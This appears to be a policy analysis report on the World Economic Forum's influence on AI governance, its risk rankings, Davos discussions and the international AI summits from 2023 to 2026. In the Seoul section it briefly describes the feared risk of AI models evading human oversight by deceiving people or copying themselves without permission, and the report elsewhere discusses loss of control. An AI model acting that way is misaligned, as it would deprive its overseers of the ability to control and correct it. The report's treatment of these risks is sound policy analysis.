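Two of the three original workstreams dealt with safety or rules, compared with two of the seven today. The work on inclusion shows how the emphasis moved. In 2024, Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, described this work in *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* as a way to help developing countries build and use AI. By January 2025 it had produced a report on "AI competitiveness".

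The publications have shifted in the same direction. Three of the five papers on the alliance's timeline for 2024 were mainly about safety or regulation, but only one of the seven for 2026 was mainly about governance. The World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* lists a consulting firm as collaborator on all seven: Accenture on three, Bain on two, and Kearney and Capgemini on one each. These firms advise companies on adopting AI, so reports written with them are unlikely to focus on reasons to slow down.

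The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) is a guide to controlling AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. It argues that organisations understand what their agents can do but struggle to decide what to authorise. Its central proposal is a profile for each agent that sets out what it may do, so that a company can enforce those limits and audit the results. Tighter permissions could prevent some serious accidents. But the guide is for companies that use agents, and catastrophic risk depends more on what the developers of frontier models decide to train and release.

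The alliance now gives a larger share of its visible work to adoption than it did at the start. Counting workstreams is a crude way to measure priorities, though, because it leaves out staff and money. The safety group also continued after the change of name, since the 2026 guide still credits members of the "Safe Systems and Technologies working group".

Governments had already moved in this direction. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and France called that month's international meeting the AI Action Summit, although the first in the series had been called the AI Safety Summit. The Forum therefore more likely followed its members and the political mood than led governments away from safety.

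### Britain's guidelines for buying AI

The strongest evidence of uptake predates both alliances. In its Unlocking Public Sector AI project, the San Francisco centre developed advice for governments on buying AI systems. Fellows from the British government's Office for AI, the consulting firm Deloitte and the software company Salesforce worked on it with Forum staff, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020). The British government launched a first version in 2019 and planned a pilot for that autumn, according to Computer Weekly's *Government launches guidelines for AI procurement*.

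The final text came out on 8 June 2020. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) states that the guidelines "were initiated through" the Forum's project. This is much better evidence than a claim by the Forum, because the government had no obvious reason to credit someone else for its own policy. The guidelines pass both the priority test and the tracing test.

They tell officials to check whether suitable data exist before looking for a supplier, and to describe the problem without specifying the technology. Officials should assess a system's likely effects at the start and revisit the assessment at key decisions. They should prefer systems whose results they can explain, and avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.

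Deloitte and Salesforce both sell to governments, so they had an interest in how governments buy. But the rules warn against dependence on one vendor, which a large supplier would be unlikely to ask for. This suggests that the companies did not simply write the rules in their own favour.

The difference test is harder to pass because the Office for AI had its own staff on the project, and the government had already published a data ethics framework and a guide to using AI in the public sector. For impact assessments, the guidelines refer readers to earlier models from the Canadian government and AI Now, a research institute in New York. Without the Forum, Britain would probably have written something similar within a year or two. The Forum may have sped up the work, which it also turned into a toolkit for other countries.

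The guidelines were also a small step. They are advice for central government departments, which must follow public purchasing law regardless. They cover bias, value for money and poor contracts, and have little to do with catastrophic risk or what governments negotiate internationally.

### Other signs of government use

In 2019 the Forum also published a framework for governments drafting a national AI strategy, which the Geneva Internet Platform's *World Economic Forum* lists among the Forum's work for policymakers. Canada and China had adopted national strategies in 2017, so the framework can't have started the practice. It could have helped governments that came later, but its publication doesn't show that any government used it.

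Ministers sometimes praise the Forum in its own announcements, but this praise is weaker evidence than the British statement. In January 2024 the United Arab Emirates' AI minister called the alliance "instrumental" in making the benefits of AI available to everyone, but did not name a policy that had changed.

Rwanda's technology minister was more specific, saying that her country's Fourth Industrial Revolution centre would work with the Forum to host a summit on AI in Africa, with the aim of agreeing a common strategy for the continent. The summit took place in Kigali in April 2025 and produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. This seems to be the closest the Forum's AI programmes have come to shaping an international agenda. But African governments were already working together on AI, and the African Union had adopted a continental strategy in 2024. Rwanda also had its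 own reasons to host, since it wants to be a regional technology hub. The Forum's network probably helped to organise the summit and attract participants.

In the most recent British case, the influence runs mainly from the government to the Forum. At Davos in January 2026, Imperial College London and the Forum launched a centre for AI innovation, partly to help carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government had published a year earlier. *Imperial and World Economic Forum announce new Centre for AI-Driven Innovation* says that the government would help design the centre's activities to match the government's growth ambitions. The centre may affect how Britain implements its policy, but the government had already chosen the direction.

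### How the OECD's principles spread

The OECD's Recommendation on AI also began with a mixed group of experts. Governments nominated them, and industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and technical bodies had some say in the choice. The experts drafted a text, and the OECD's intergovernmental bodies then revised it. South Korea chaired both the expert group and the committee that took over the draft. A government representative interviewed for *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) said the chairman steered the discussion towards something the United States could accept.

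OECD governments adopted the recommendation in May 2019. The next month the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it, with much of the same wording. In 2020 a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes as built around a shared commitment to the OECD text. By 2024 the recommendation had 47 adherents, nine of them outside the OECD.

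The OECD's definition of an AI system went furthest, because it entered binding law. OECD governments revised it in November 2023, while European legislators were finishing the AI Act. The definition and the Act both describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and they list nearly the same outputs: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The wording is close enough to pass the tracing test easily. The influence probably ran both ways, since the European Commission takes part in the OECD's work and the revision suited the law then under negotiation.

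The text gained its reach when governments adopted it in May 2019. Until then it was a draft by well-connected experts, much like the Presidio Recommendations. Afterwards, a G20 host could offer it to other governments as something the United States and most of Europe had already accepted, and European legislators could use the definition knowing that their main trading partners recognised it. Agreement among governments was especially valuable because it makes a text stand out in a crowded field. Faveri and a co-author have catalogued more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and companies often don't know which to follow.

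The wording of the OECD's definition of AI also mattered, because it was short and general enough for different legal systems. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI was adopted by far more countries than had backed the OECD's text, but it deliberately avoids giving a single definition of AI, so legislators who needed one could not copy it from there.

The expert group also had an advantage over the Forum's 2023 summit because it worked for an organisation whose governments had agreed to consider the result. The same was true of the UN working group that proposed the Internet Governance Forum. The summit sent its recommendations to policymakers in general, none of whom had to reply.

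### Who sets the AI governance agenda

Natorski's study is a useful check on claims about informal influence because it covers several international processes. It draws on public documents, interviews and attendance at meetings on AI up to mid-2025. Companies, experts and campaigners took part in most of these processes, often at an early stage, but Natorski concludes that states kept the decisive say over the agenda, the final text and who would carry it out.

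The G7 took up AI under the presidencies of Japan in 2016, Italy in 2017 and Canada in 2018. Experts and outside groups contributed to the Council of Europe's convention, but states negotiated the most sensitive parts behind closed doors at the request of the United States. At UNESCO, an expert group wrote the first draft, which states then renegotiated while Russia and Iran tried to obstruct the talks.

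The UN is a partial exception. Natorski found that the Secretary-General and UN agencies also played a very active part in setting its agenda. AI came up in about 39 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2023, compared with two in 2017. The UN officials are not elected, and some attend Davos, but they have mandates and staff of their own.

A serious objection to using this study as evidence against the Forum's influence is that only states can put an item on the G7's programme or vote on a UN resolution, so a study of formal decisions will nearly always find states in charge. Such a study can't show where a minister first heard an idea. The Forum made the fourth industrial revolution the theme of Davos in January 2016, three months before Japan brought AI to the G7's technology ministers. The Forum could therefore have had some influence, although Japanese officials had started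 studying the subject in 2015.

Natorski's finding is also consistent with lobbying by the largest technology companies, which may persuade governments that then set the formal agenda. Those companies hardly need the Forum for that. The Forum is more likely to make a difference for people who can't easily reach a minister in a powerful country, such as officials from a small country's technology ministry or a safety researcher without political contacts.

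## How the Forum's risk survey and annual meeting present AI risk

The Forum's AI working groups write mostly for specialists. Its *Global Risks Report* and annual meeting reach many more ministers and chief executives, so they are more likely to affect how leaders think about catastrophic AI risk. The report ranks AI as a serious danger over ten years but a minor one over two. Speakers at Davos have warned about loss of control every year since 2024, though in only a small share of the sessions.

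### How the Forum ranks risks

The Forum has published its Global Risks Report since 2006. The rankings come from a survey, and staff write the accompanying chapters with the help of interviews and workshops. The survey for the latest edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and those completed in under two minutes.

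Business supplied 38 percent of respondents, universities 24 percent, civil society 13 percent, and governments and international organisations 10 percent each. More than half lived in Europe or North America. The Forum recruits them through its own network, so the survey shows what people around the Forum worry about, not necessarily what specialists in each risk believe. Nobody is an expert on all 33 risks, which range from inflation to ecosystem collapse.

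Respondents rated the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum ranked the risks by average score. In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2026.

Neither question produces a probability. If everyone thought a risk was the second most likely cause of a crisis, nobody would pick it and it would score zero. The phrase "likely impact" in the severity question is ambiguous. Some respondents may have rated how bad the event would be if it happened, and others may have given it a lower rating because they thought it wouldn't happen. In editions before 2022, the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately, so readers could at least distinguish unlikely but severe risks from likely but minor ones.

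Averaging also works badly for extreme risks. Suppose 90 of 100 people rate AI a 4 on the survey's scale, and the other ten rate it a 7 because they fear it could kill most of humanity. The average is 4.3, so AI would rank below a risk that all 100 people rate a 5, such as a long recession. The ten can't show that they mean something thousands of times worse than a recession, because the scale stops at 7.

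### What the survey counts as an AI risk

The World Economic Forum defines "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This definition covers anything from a wave of layoffs to human extinction, so two survey respondents who both give AI a 6 may be thinking of different events and may want their governments to do opposite things.

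Some of the worst AI harms could also fall under other headings. A respondent who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could reasonably choose AI, biological weapons, or "frontier technologies", which includes biotechnology. Job losses from automation belong in the survey's unemployment category, and AI-written propaganda could go under misinformation. The AI ranking is therefore a poor measure of concern about catastrophic AI risk, because it includes many smaller harms and leaves out some of the largest.

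### AI in the rankings since 2024

| Edition | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years | Most likely crisis that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Outside the top ten | 6th | Not comparable |
| 2025 | Outside the top ten | 6th | Outside the top ten |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th | 8th, chosen by 4 percent |

The last column has no comparable figure for 2024 because respondents could choose several risks that year. The pattern in the other columns has hardly changed. The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked AI sixth among ten-year risks, and the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade (2024) noted that AI ranked low in the immediate term but loomed "much larger over the decade". In 2026 AI rose further between the two lists than any other risk.

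The 4 percent who expected AI to cause a crisis in 2026 amount to about 50 people. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals, came first with 18 percent. AI ranked eighth on that question but thirtieth over two years, which can happen when a small group is very worried about AI and most respondents give it a low score.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked low over two years because respondents may see its harms as distant, or may have counted them under other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation is plausible, since misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth. But a minister reading the summary will mostly see AI near the bottom of the list until 2028, which for many governments is after the next election.

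Business leaders gave different answers when the Forum asked about their own countries. In another survey, from March to June 2025, more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their country within two years. AI ranked in the top five in 20 countries and first in three, including Germany and Kuwait. The answers don't show what the executives feared about AI. Those in Germany could easily have been worried about losing customers to foreign competitors that use AI better.

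Concern about technology in general has grown. In *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years*, the World Economic Forum (2026) notes that the 2022 edition had only one technological risk in each top ten. The latest has two on the two-year list and three on the ten-year list. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could by itself explain much of the change, since the respondents were reading the same news as everyone else.

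### The chapter on AI

The 2026 report includes a chapter called "AI at large", which covers catastrophic risk much more directly than the survey does. The World Economic Forum calls loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". The chapter describes this mainly as a gradual process that requires no sudden leap in AI's abilities. AI agents and robots would take over more of the work of running companies, governments and armies, and people would lose a little influence each time. The chapter adds that when developers use AI to build better AI, they may stop understanding their own systems, and progress may become too fast for regulators to follow.

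This account of the problem is serious but only two paragraphs long. It appears in the chapter's section on people losing their sense of purpose, after passages on loneliness, data centres' water use and deepfakes. The chapter opens with three points, on unemployment, loss of meaning and military escalation. Someone who read only those points could miss that the Forum considers loss of control the gravest danger.

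The chapter gives more space to weapons. In one example, an automated warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, another country's AI responds, and a war begins before any leader has made a decision. The chapter mentions that countries have begun using AI in parts of nuclear command. It also warns that small groups might use AI to design biological weapons, and that rival powers are deploying military AI too quickly to test it properly.

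The chapter begins with jobs, which shape much of the rest of the discussion. It cites one estimate that 170 million new jobs will appear by 2030 while 92 million disappear, a net gain of 78 million. It contrasts this with a forecast that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The second forecast matches one that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the press in May 2025, so he evidently didn't need a speech at Davos to publicize it.

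The chapter's proposals deal mostly with work and welfare. They include retraining, closer monitoring of labour markets, public digital infrastructure and support for people who lose their jobs. Only the last paragraph discusses safety. It calls for minimum standards, especially for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems, and says that these would need cooperation similar to that on nuclear or biological weapons. It doesn't propose a body to set the standards, a limit on what developers may train or a deadline for governments to agree. The chapter therefore gives diplomats no draft to work from, and it has little distinctive wording that researchers could trace into later agreements.

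The chapter recommends remedies, and they fit its framing of AI as primarily a shock to employment. The argument that a risk report is supposed to identify dangers, and that other bodies can work out remedies, is therefore only a partial defense of the Forum. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (World Economic Forum, 2024) had a similar imbalance between question and answer, at least in its preface, which asked whether an arms race in experimental technologies could threaten humanity's existence and then turned to the general decline of cooperation.

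### What followed from high rankings

Environmental risks have been at or near the top of the Forum's lists for a decade, so they offer a better test than AI of whether a high ranking leads to action. In January 2020, the five risks that respondents considered most likely were all environmental. For the next two years, the 2022 edition ranked extreme weather first and failure to act on climate change third. Environmental risks still dominated every time frame in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024).

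By 2026 much of this short-term concern about the environment had gone. Extreme weather ranked fourth on the two-year list, damage to the Earth's major systems had fallen seven places to 24th, and loss of biodiversity five places to 26th. The average two-year severity score of every environmental risk also fell, so new worries about trade and war don't fully explain the lower rankings. The same three risks still topped the ten-year list. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. Respondents had apparently got used to thinking of the environment as a grave problem for later, which is also how they rank AI.

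Governments acted on climate change during these years, but the timing suggests the Forum deserves little credit. They adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, a month before failure to deal with climate change first topped the Forum's list of risks by impact. Negotiations had been running since the early 1990s, and the UN's scientific panel on climate had been advising governments even longer.

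The clearest example of the Forum influencing a government's environmental policy came from a campaign rather than from its risk rankings. At Davos in January 2020 the Forum launched a platform to support planting and protecting a trillion trees, and President Trump announced there that the United States would join. That October he signed an executive order creating a council of federal agencies to support the effort. But he was also taking the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect three weeks after the order. Planting trees was popular and politically easy, whereas limiting emissions would have meant confronting industries that supported him. A forum may find the same with AI, where skills programmes are much easier to win support for than limits on the most capable models.

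Infectious disease is an example of how quickly the rankings follow events. The Forum's first risk report warned of a flu pandemic. In the January 2020 edition, respondents ranked infectious disease tenth for impact and left it out of the top ten for likelihood, although the new coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan. A year later they ranked it first for impact. By 2025 it had fallen to 27th in the two-year outlook, where it remained in 2026. The chance of another pandemic can't have changed that much, but respondents' memories of the last one had faded.

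### The Event 201 exercise

The Forum had also held a pandemic exercise, Event 201, in New York on 18 October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen people from business, government and public health played members of an emergency board advising the world during an outbreak. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people in Brazil, spread through international travel and killed 65 million people in 18 months.

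COVID-19 appeared within weeks, and the resemblance fed a conspiracy theory that the organisers had planned the pandemic. Their choice of a coronavirus was unsurprising, because coronaviruses had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and the MERS outbreaks that began in 2012, so specialists considered another outbreak likely. The organisers said in January 2020 that the exercise had not been a prediction.

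George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, took part in the exercise, as did a senior official from its American counterpart. It therefore reached people with authority in two of the countries whose response would matter most, only weeks before they needed it. There is no good evidence that either government responded differently as a result.

In January 2020 the exercise's three organisers published recommendations, which included building larger international stockpiles of medical supplies and keeping trade and travel going during a severe pandemic. Governments soon did roughly the opposite. Dozens restricted exports of masks and other medical goods, and most closed their borders to many travellers, though the border closures may have been sensible in some cases.

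Event 201 is weaker evidence against the Forum than it first appears, because three months was too short for any exercise to change national policy. CEPI, the vaccine coalition the Forum had helped to found, already had staff and money, so it could act at once and announced grants for coronavirus vaccines at Davos in January 2020. Event 201's recommendations still needed governments to adopt them, during an emergency in which each government was putting its own population first.

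### AI at Davos in 2024 and 2025

AI was one of four main themes at Davos in 2024, under the title "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society". The title framed AI as a source of growth before the sessions began. Digital Watch, a DiploFoundation service that monitors digital policy, used an AI tool to help follow 49 public sessions on AI and digital subjects. According to its report *AI and Digital @ WEF 2024 in Davos* (2024), the tool counted 3,425 arguments and classified 58 percent as positive and 20 percent as negative.

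Those percentages need some caution because they also include positive remarks about electric cars or digital payments. The subjects discussed are more informative. Digital Watch grouped the AI discussion into seven questions, on trust, open-source models, inequality, truth, jobs, cybersecurity and governance. Loss of control was not one of them, but it came up indirectly under open-source models, where some speakers thought vague fears about future AI were leading governments to propose excessive rules.

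Li Qiang, China's premier, may have given the plainest warning about AI at the 2024 Davos meeting. He said that people must control machines and that AI development needed a red line. But China had already called for AI to remain under human control in an initiative it published in October 2023, so Li can't have picked up the idea at the meeting. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also warned about AI in his speech, six months after he had raised its dangers in the UN Security Council.

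The number of sessions Digital Watch tracked rose to 75 in 2025. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025) announced the "End of the 'AI Doom' Era" and described a move towards more immediate problems such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Much of the programme was about using AI in business, health care and government. For example, the AI Global Alliance, as it is now called, released papers on adopting AI in manufacturing, energy and finance.

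Speakers still discussed catastrophic risks from AI at that year's meeting. The session in which they said "AI" most often was "The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?", about systems that could match people at most mental work. Yoshua Bengio warned there that humanity could lose control of such systems, while Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that the technology would mainly give people more power to solve problems. In another session, Amodei worried that AI could strengthen authoritarian governments, while the heads of business software and internet companies alongside him talked more about the benefits.

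Digital Watch's summaries allow a rough estimate of how much of the 2025 programme dealt with extreme risk. Of the 75 sessions, only the one on artificial general intelligence seems to have been mainly about control and superintelligence, which is just over 1 percent. Three more, on AI governance, national security and technology in the world, also touched on long-term dangers, and including them raises the share to about 5 percent. Some of the 75 sessions had little to do with AI, such as those on cryptocurrency, so the share among AI sessions would be somewhat higher. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the private meetings.

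Digital Watch also observed that AI debates at Davos have "consistently amplified the dominant narratives of their time". It described 2023 as a mixture of excitement and existential fear, and 2024 as more optimistic. If that is right, the programme reflects ideas that were already fashionable among attendees. It would then be a useful guide to elite opinion but have little independent influence on governments, which hear the same narratives from their own advisers.

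### AI at Davos in 2026

The World Economic Forum said the changes brought by AI and other new technologies would be a "key focus" of its 2026 meeting. This time extreme risk had one of the most prominent places on the programme. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed it in a session called "The Day After AGI".

Amodei and Hassabis disagreed about timing. Amodei thought AI might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. The dangers Amodei listed were loss of control of highly autonomous systems, their use by individuals for bioterrorism, and their misuse by governments. Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination, and Amodei said he would prefer a slower pace too.

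It is remarkable that the heads of two leading AI companies said this to an audience of politicians and investors. But neither committed his company to slowing down, and both gave the reason that competitors would carry on. Amodei's preferred remedy was to stop selling advanced chips to China. That could allow more time for safety work, but it would also protect American developers, including his own company, from Chinese competition.

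Bengio also spoke again, on a panel about the next phase of AI research. He has argued for building systems that help people understand the world but have no goals of their own, since an AI with no goals has no reason to resist correction. This proposal is more specific than anything in the "AI at large" chapter.

The week's biggest attraction was probably Elon Musk, whom Larry Fink interviewed on the fourth day. *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's own live blog (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), reported that Fink began by asking about AI in robotics, space and energy "all at the same time". Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human within about a year, and talked mostly about the abundance that AI and robots would create. According to Digital Watch's *Closing Remarks*, the organisers mentioned AI among the contested issues that need real dialogue, and ended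 the meeting with Musk's line that it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. That advice is harmless for most business decisions, but when a risk can't be undone, mistaken optimism does much more harm than mistaken pessimism.

The Forum livestreamed more than 220 sessions from Davos in 2025. If the 2026 programme was about as large, even ten sessions on catastrophic AI risk would have made up less than 5 percent of it. But counting sessions gives a half-empty workshop the same weight as a conversation between Amodei and Hassabis, and extreme risk received much more attention from audiences and the press in 2026 than in 2025.

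None of this easily passes the difference test. Amodei had testified to the US Senate in 2023, Hassabis had been meeting heads of government for years, and Bengio was leading an international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned. Any minister who wanted to hear their views could have done so without attending Davos. The meeting may have reached people who would not have sought out those views, such as finance ministers and the chairs of large pension funds, but it is unknown whether any of them acted on what they heard.

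### Plans for January 2027

According to McKinsey's *What is Davos?*, the next meeting runs from 18 to 22 January 2027 under the theme "Deliberate Conversations on the Future". Its five topics are people, technology, growth, planet and geoeconomics. AI will certainly come up under technology and probably under the other four, but the topic titles don't show how much time the organisers will give to AI safety.

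Some of the preparation for Davos took place in Dubai in October 2026, at a meeting of the Forum's expert councils. In Al Bayan's *من دبي إلى دافوس.. مخرجات الاجتماعات السنوية نواة أساسية لأجندة 2027* (2026), Ruqaya Al Balooshi, an official in the UAE prime minister's office, said the meeting's results would help shape the Davos agenda. Joint teams from the Forum and the UAE government work on the Dubai programme all year. She also mentioned that the Forum and Dubai's city government are offering a new award for AI assistants.

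Al Balooshi had an obvious interest in making her country's role sound important. Still, the arrangement she describes gives a government a regular part in choosing what the Forum discusses. The UAE has invested heavily in AI and wants to be a centre for it, so it has good reason to prefer sessions about using the technology. If a January session at Davos resembles a policy the UAE adopts later that year, the idea may have started in Dubai.

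## How the host shaped the agenda of the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The international AI summits attract many of the same guests as Davos, but a government hosts each one. Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, whose executives endorsed the Forum's AI Governance Alliance at its launch in 2023, all signed safety promises at the Seoul summit eleven months later. The summits therefore help to distinguish who attends a meeting from who decides its outcome, which is hard to do at Davos.

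Extreme risk was the main subject of the first summit, at Bletchley Park, but the declaration of the fourth, in New Delhi, did not mention it. Leading AI companies attended all four summits. The host governments' priorities explain the change in agenda better than pressure from companies does, although companies strongly influenced the promises they themselves made.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

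The British government called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It also chose the guests, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, kept China on the list despite objections from within his party.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They began with AI's benefits, then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned loss of control, which they described as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They set no limits on developers, but agreed to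 study the risks together, develop policies at home and meet again.

Under the summit's voluntary testing deal, four leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

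The institutes have outlasted the political mood that produced them. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the summit, and Faveri and colleagues record that Canada launched its own in November 2024. The British and American institutes have since dropped "Safety" from their names, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Chaired by Yoshua Bengio, it reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers can reduce the risks. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers loss of control, misuse, accidents and wider social effects, and notes where experts disagree. It makes no policy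 recommendations, so it can inform a government's agenda but doesn't give diplomats a proposal to adopt.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit. On the first day, the European Union and the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and did not mention catastrophic harm.

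Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were much more specific the next day. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group make or acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This is the most detailed account of catastrophic risk that governments have agreed on at any of the four summits. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting, but China did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted.

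The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe unless somebody reduced them. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The leaders had meanwhile signed an annex on safety science. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) records this as an agreement to establish an international network of AI institutes, but the leaders expressed only a "shared ambition to develop" one. The network went on to hold its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

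### The Seoul company commitments

Sixteen companies made the summit's most concrete promises. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with Zhipu from China, two firms from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, at what level it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If its safeguards could not achieve this, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The document also shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

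METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tracked these frameworks. The first edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, found only three detailed public policies with the elements promised in Seoul, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul, and the others were Magic and Nvidia. The remaining six original signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute, were not on METR's list.

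The commitments only partly pass the priority test. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit, so governments were asking the rest of the industry to adopt an existing practice. Some of the later companies might have published policies anyway, but publicly committing to a deadline probably made them do it sooner. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar provision. The voluntary commitments therefore preceded similar binding rules, though legislators could also have copied the companies directly.

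A published framework doesn't show that a company will stop when it reaches its own threshold. The company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and has a commercial reason to find the model safe enough. Even so, outsiders can now compare what a company does with what it wrote, which was impossible for most developers in 2023.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit and India co-chaired it. The French government's priorities were already visible in September 2024, when President Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, issued a joint declaration. They supported safe and "risk-aware" AI, but stressed creativity, benefits for the planet and the inclusion of under-represented people (Government of Canada, 2024).

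The final text followed these priorities closely. In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories promised to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, study its effects on jobs and limit its environmental costs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risk they named was to "information integrity", mainly from false or misleading content. They did not mention the network of institutes, the International AI Safety Report or the thresholds that ministers had planned to have ready by then.

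Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the Élysée's list reaches 58 only by counting Estonia twice. The French organisers also accepted signatures from outside government, including those of the AI company Hugging Face and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

The United States and Britain refused to sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government later complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American objection seems to have been nearly the opposite. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's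 executive order on AI the month before, and Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Adding stronger language on risk to win over Britain would therefore probably have made the text even less attractive to the United States.

The Paris summit did produce some institutions, but none was designed to deal with catastrophic risk. Nine countries founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the International Energy Agency agreed to run an observatory on AI's energy use. The participants also planned a network to study AI's effects on work.

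### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the global South. It wanted the summit to spread AI's benefits to more countries and to present India as a major AI power. The Indian government brought in heads of state and technology executives, but the event was also a public gathering with hundreds of thousands of participants.

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) covers skills, science, energy efficiency, economic growth and affordable access to AI. Its section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley. In that section, the governments recognise the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", and note that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, but they don't say what might go wrong. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers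 no binding steps* (2026) reports that the text contains only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments.

The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The first count of endorsements was 88 countries and international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put it at 91. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected centralised oversight of AI. According to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), he also encouraged countries to build their AI systems on American technology.

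Companies made new promises here too, but on different subjects from those in Seoul. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Neither promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, though the second has some value for safety because better testing in Hindi or Swahili could reveal dangerous behaviour that English tests miss.

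It is too early to judge how well companies have kept both promises. The investment announcements were much larger, with India's electronics minister expecting more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years. Nolan reported that some policymakers found the event more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

### The four texts compared

The table counts words in each summit's main declaration, excluding titles and lists of signatories. For Seoul, it uses the leaders' declaration.

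| Term | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Loss of control" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
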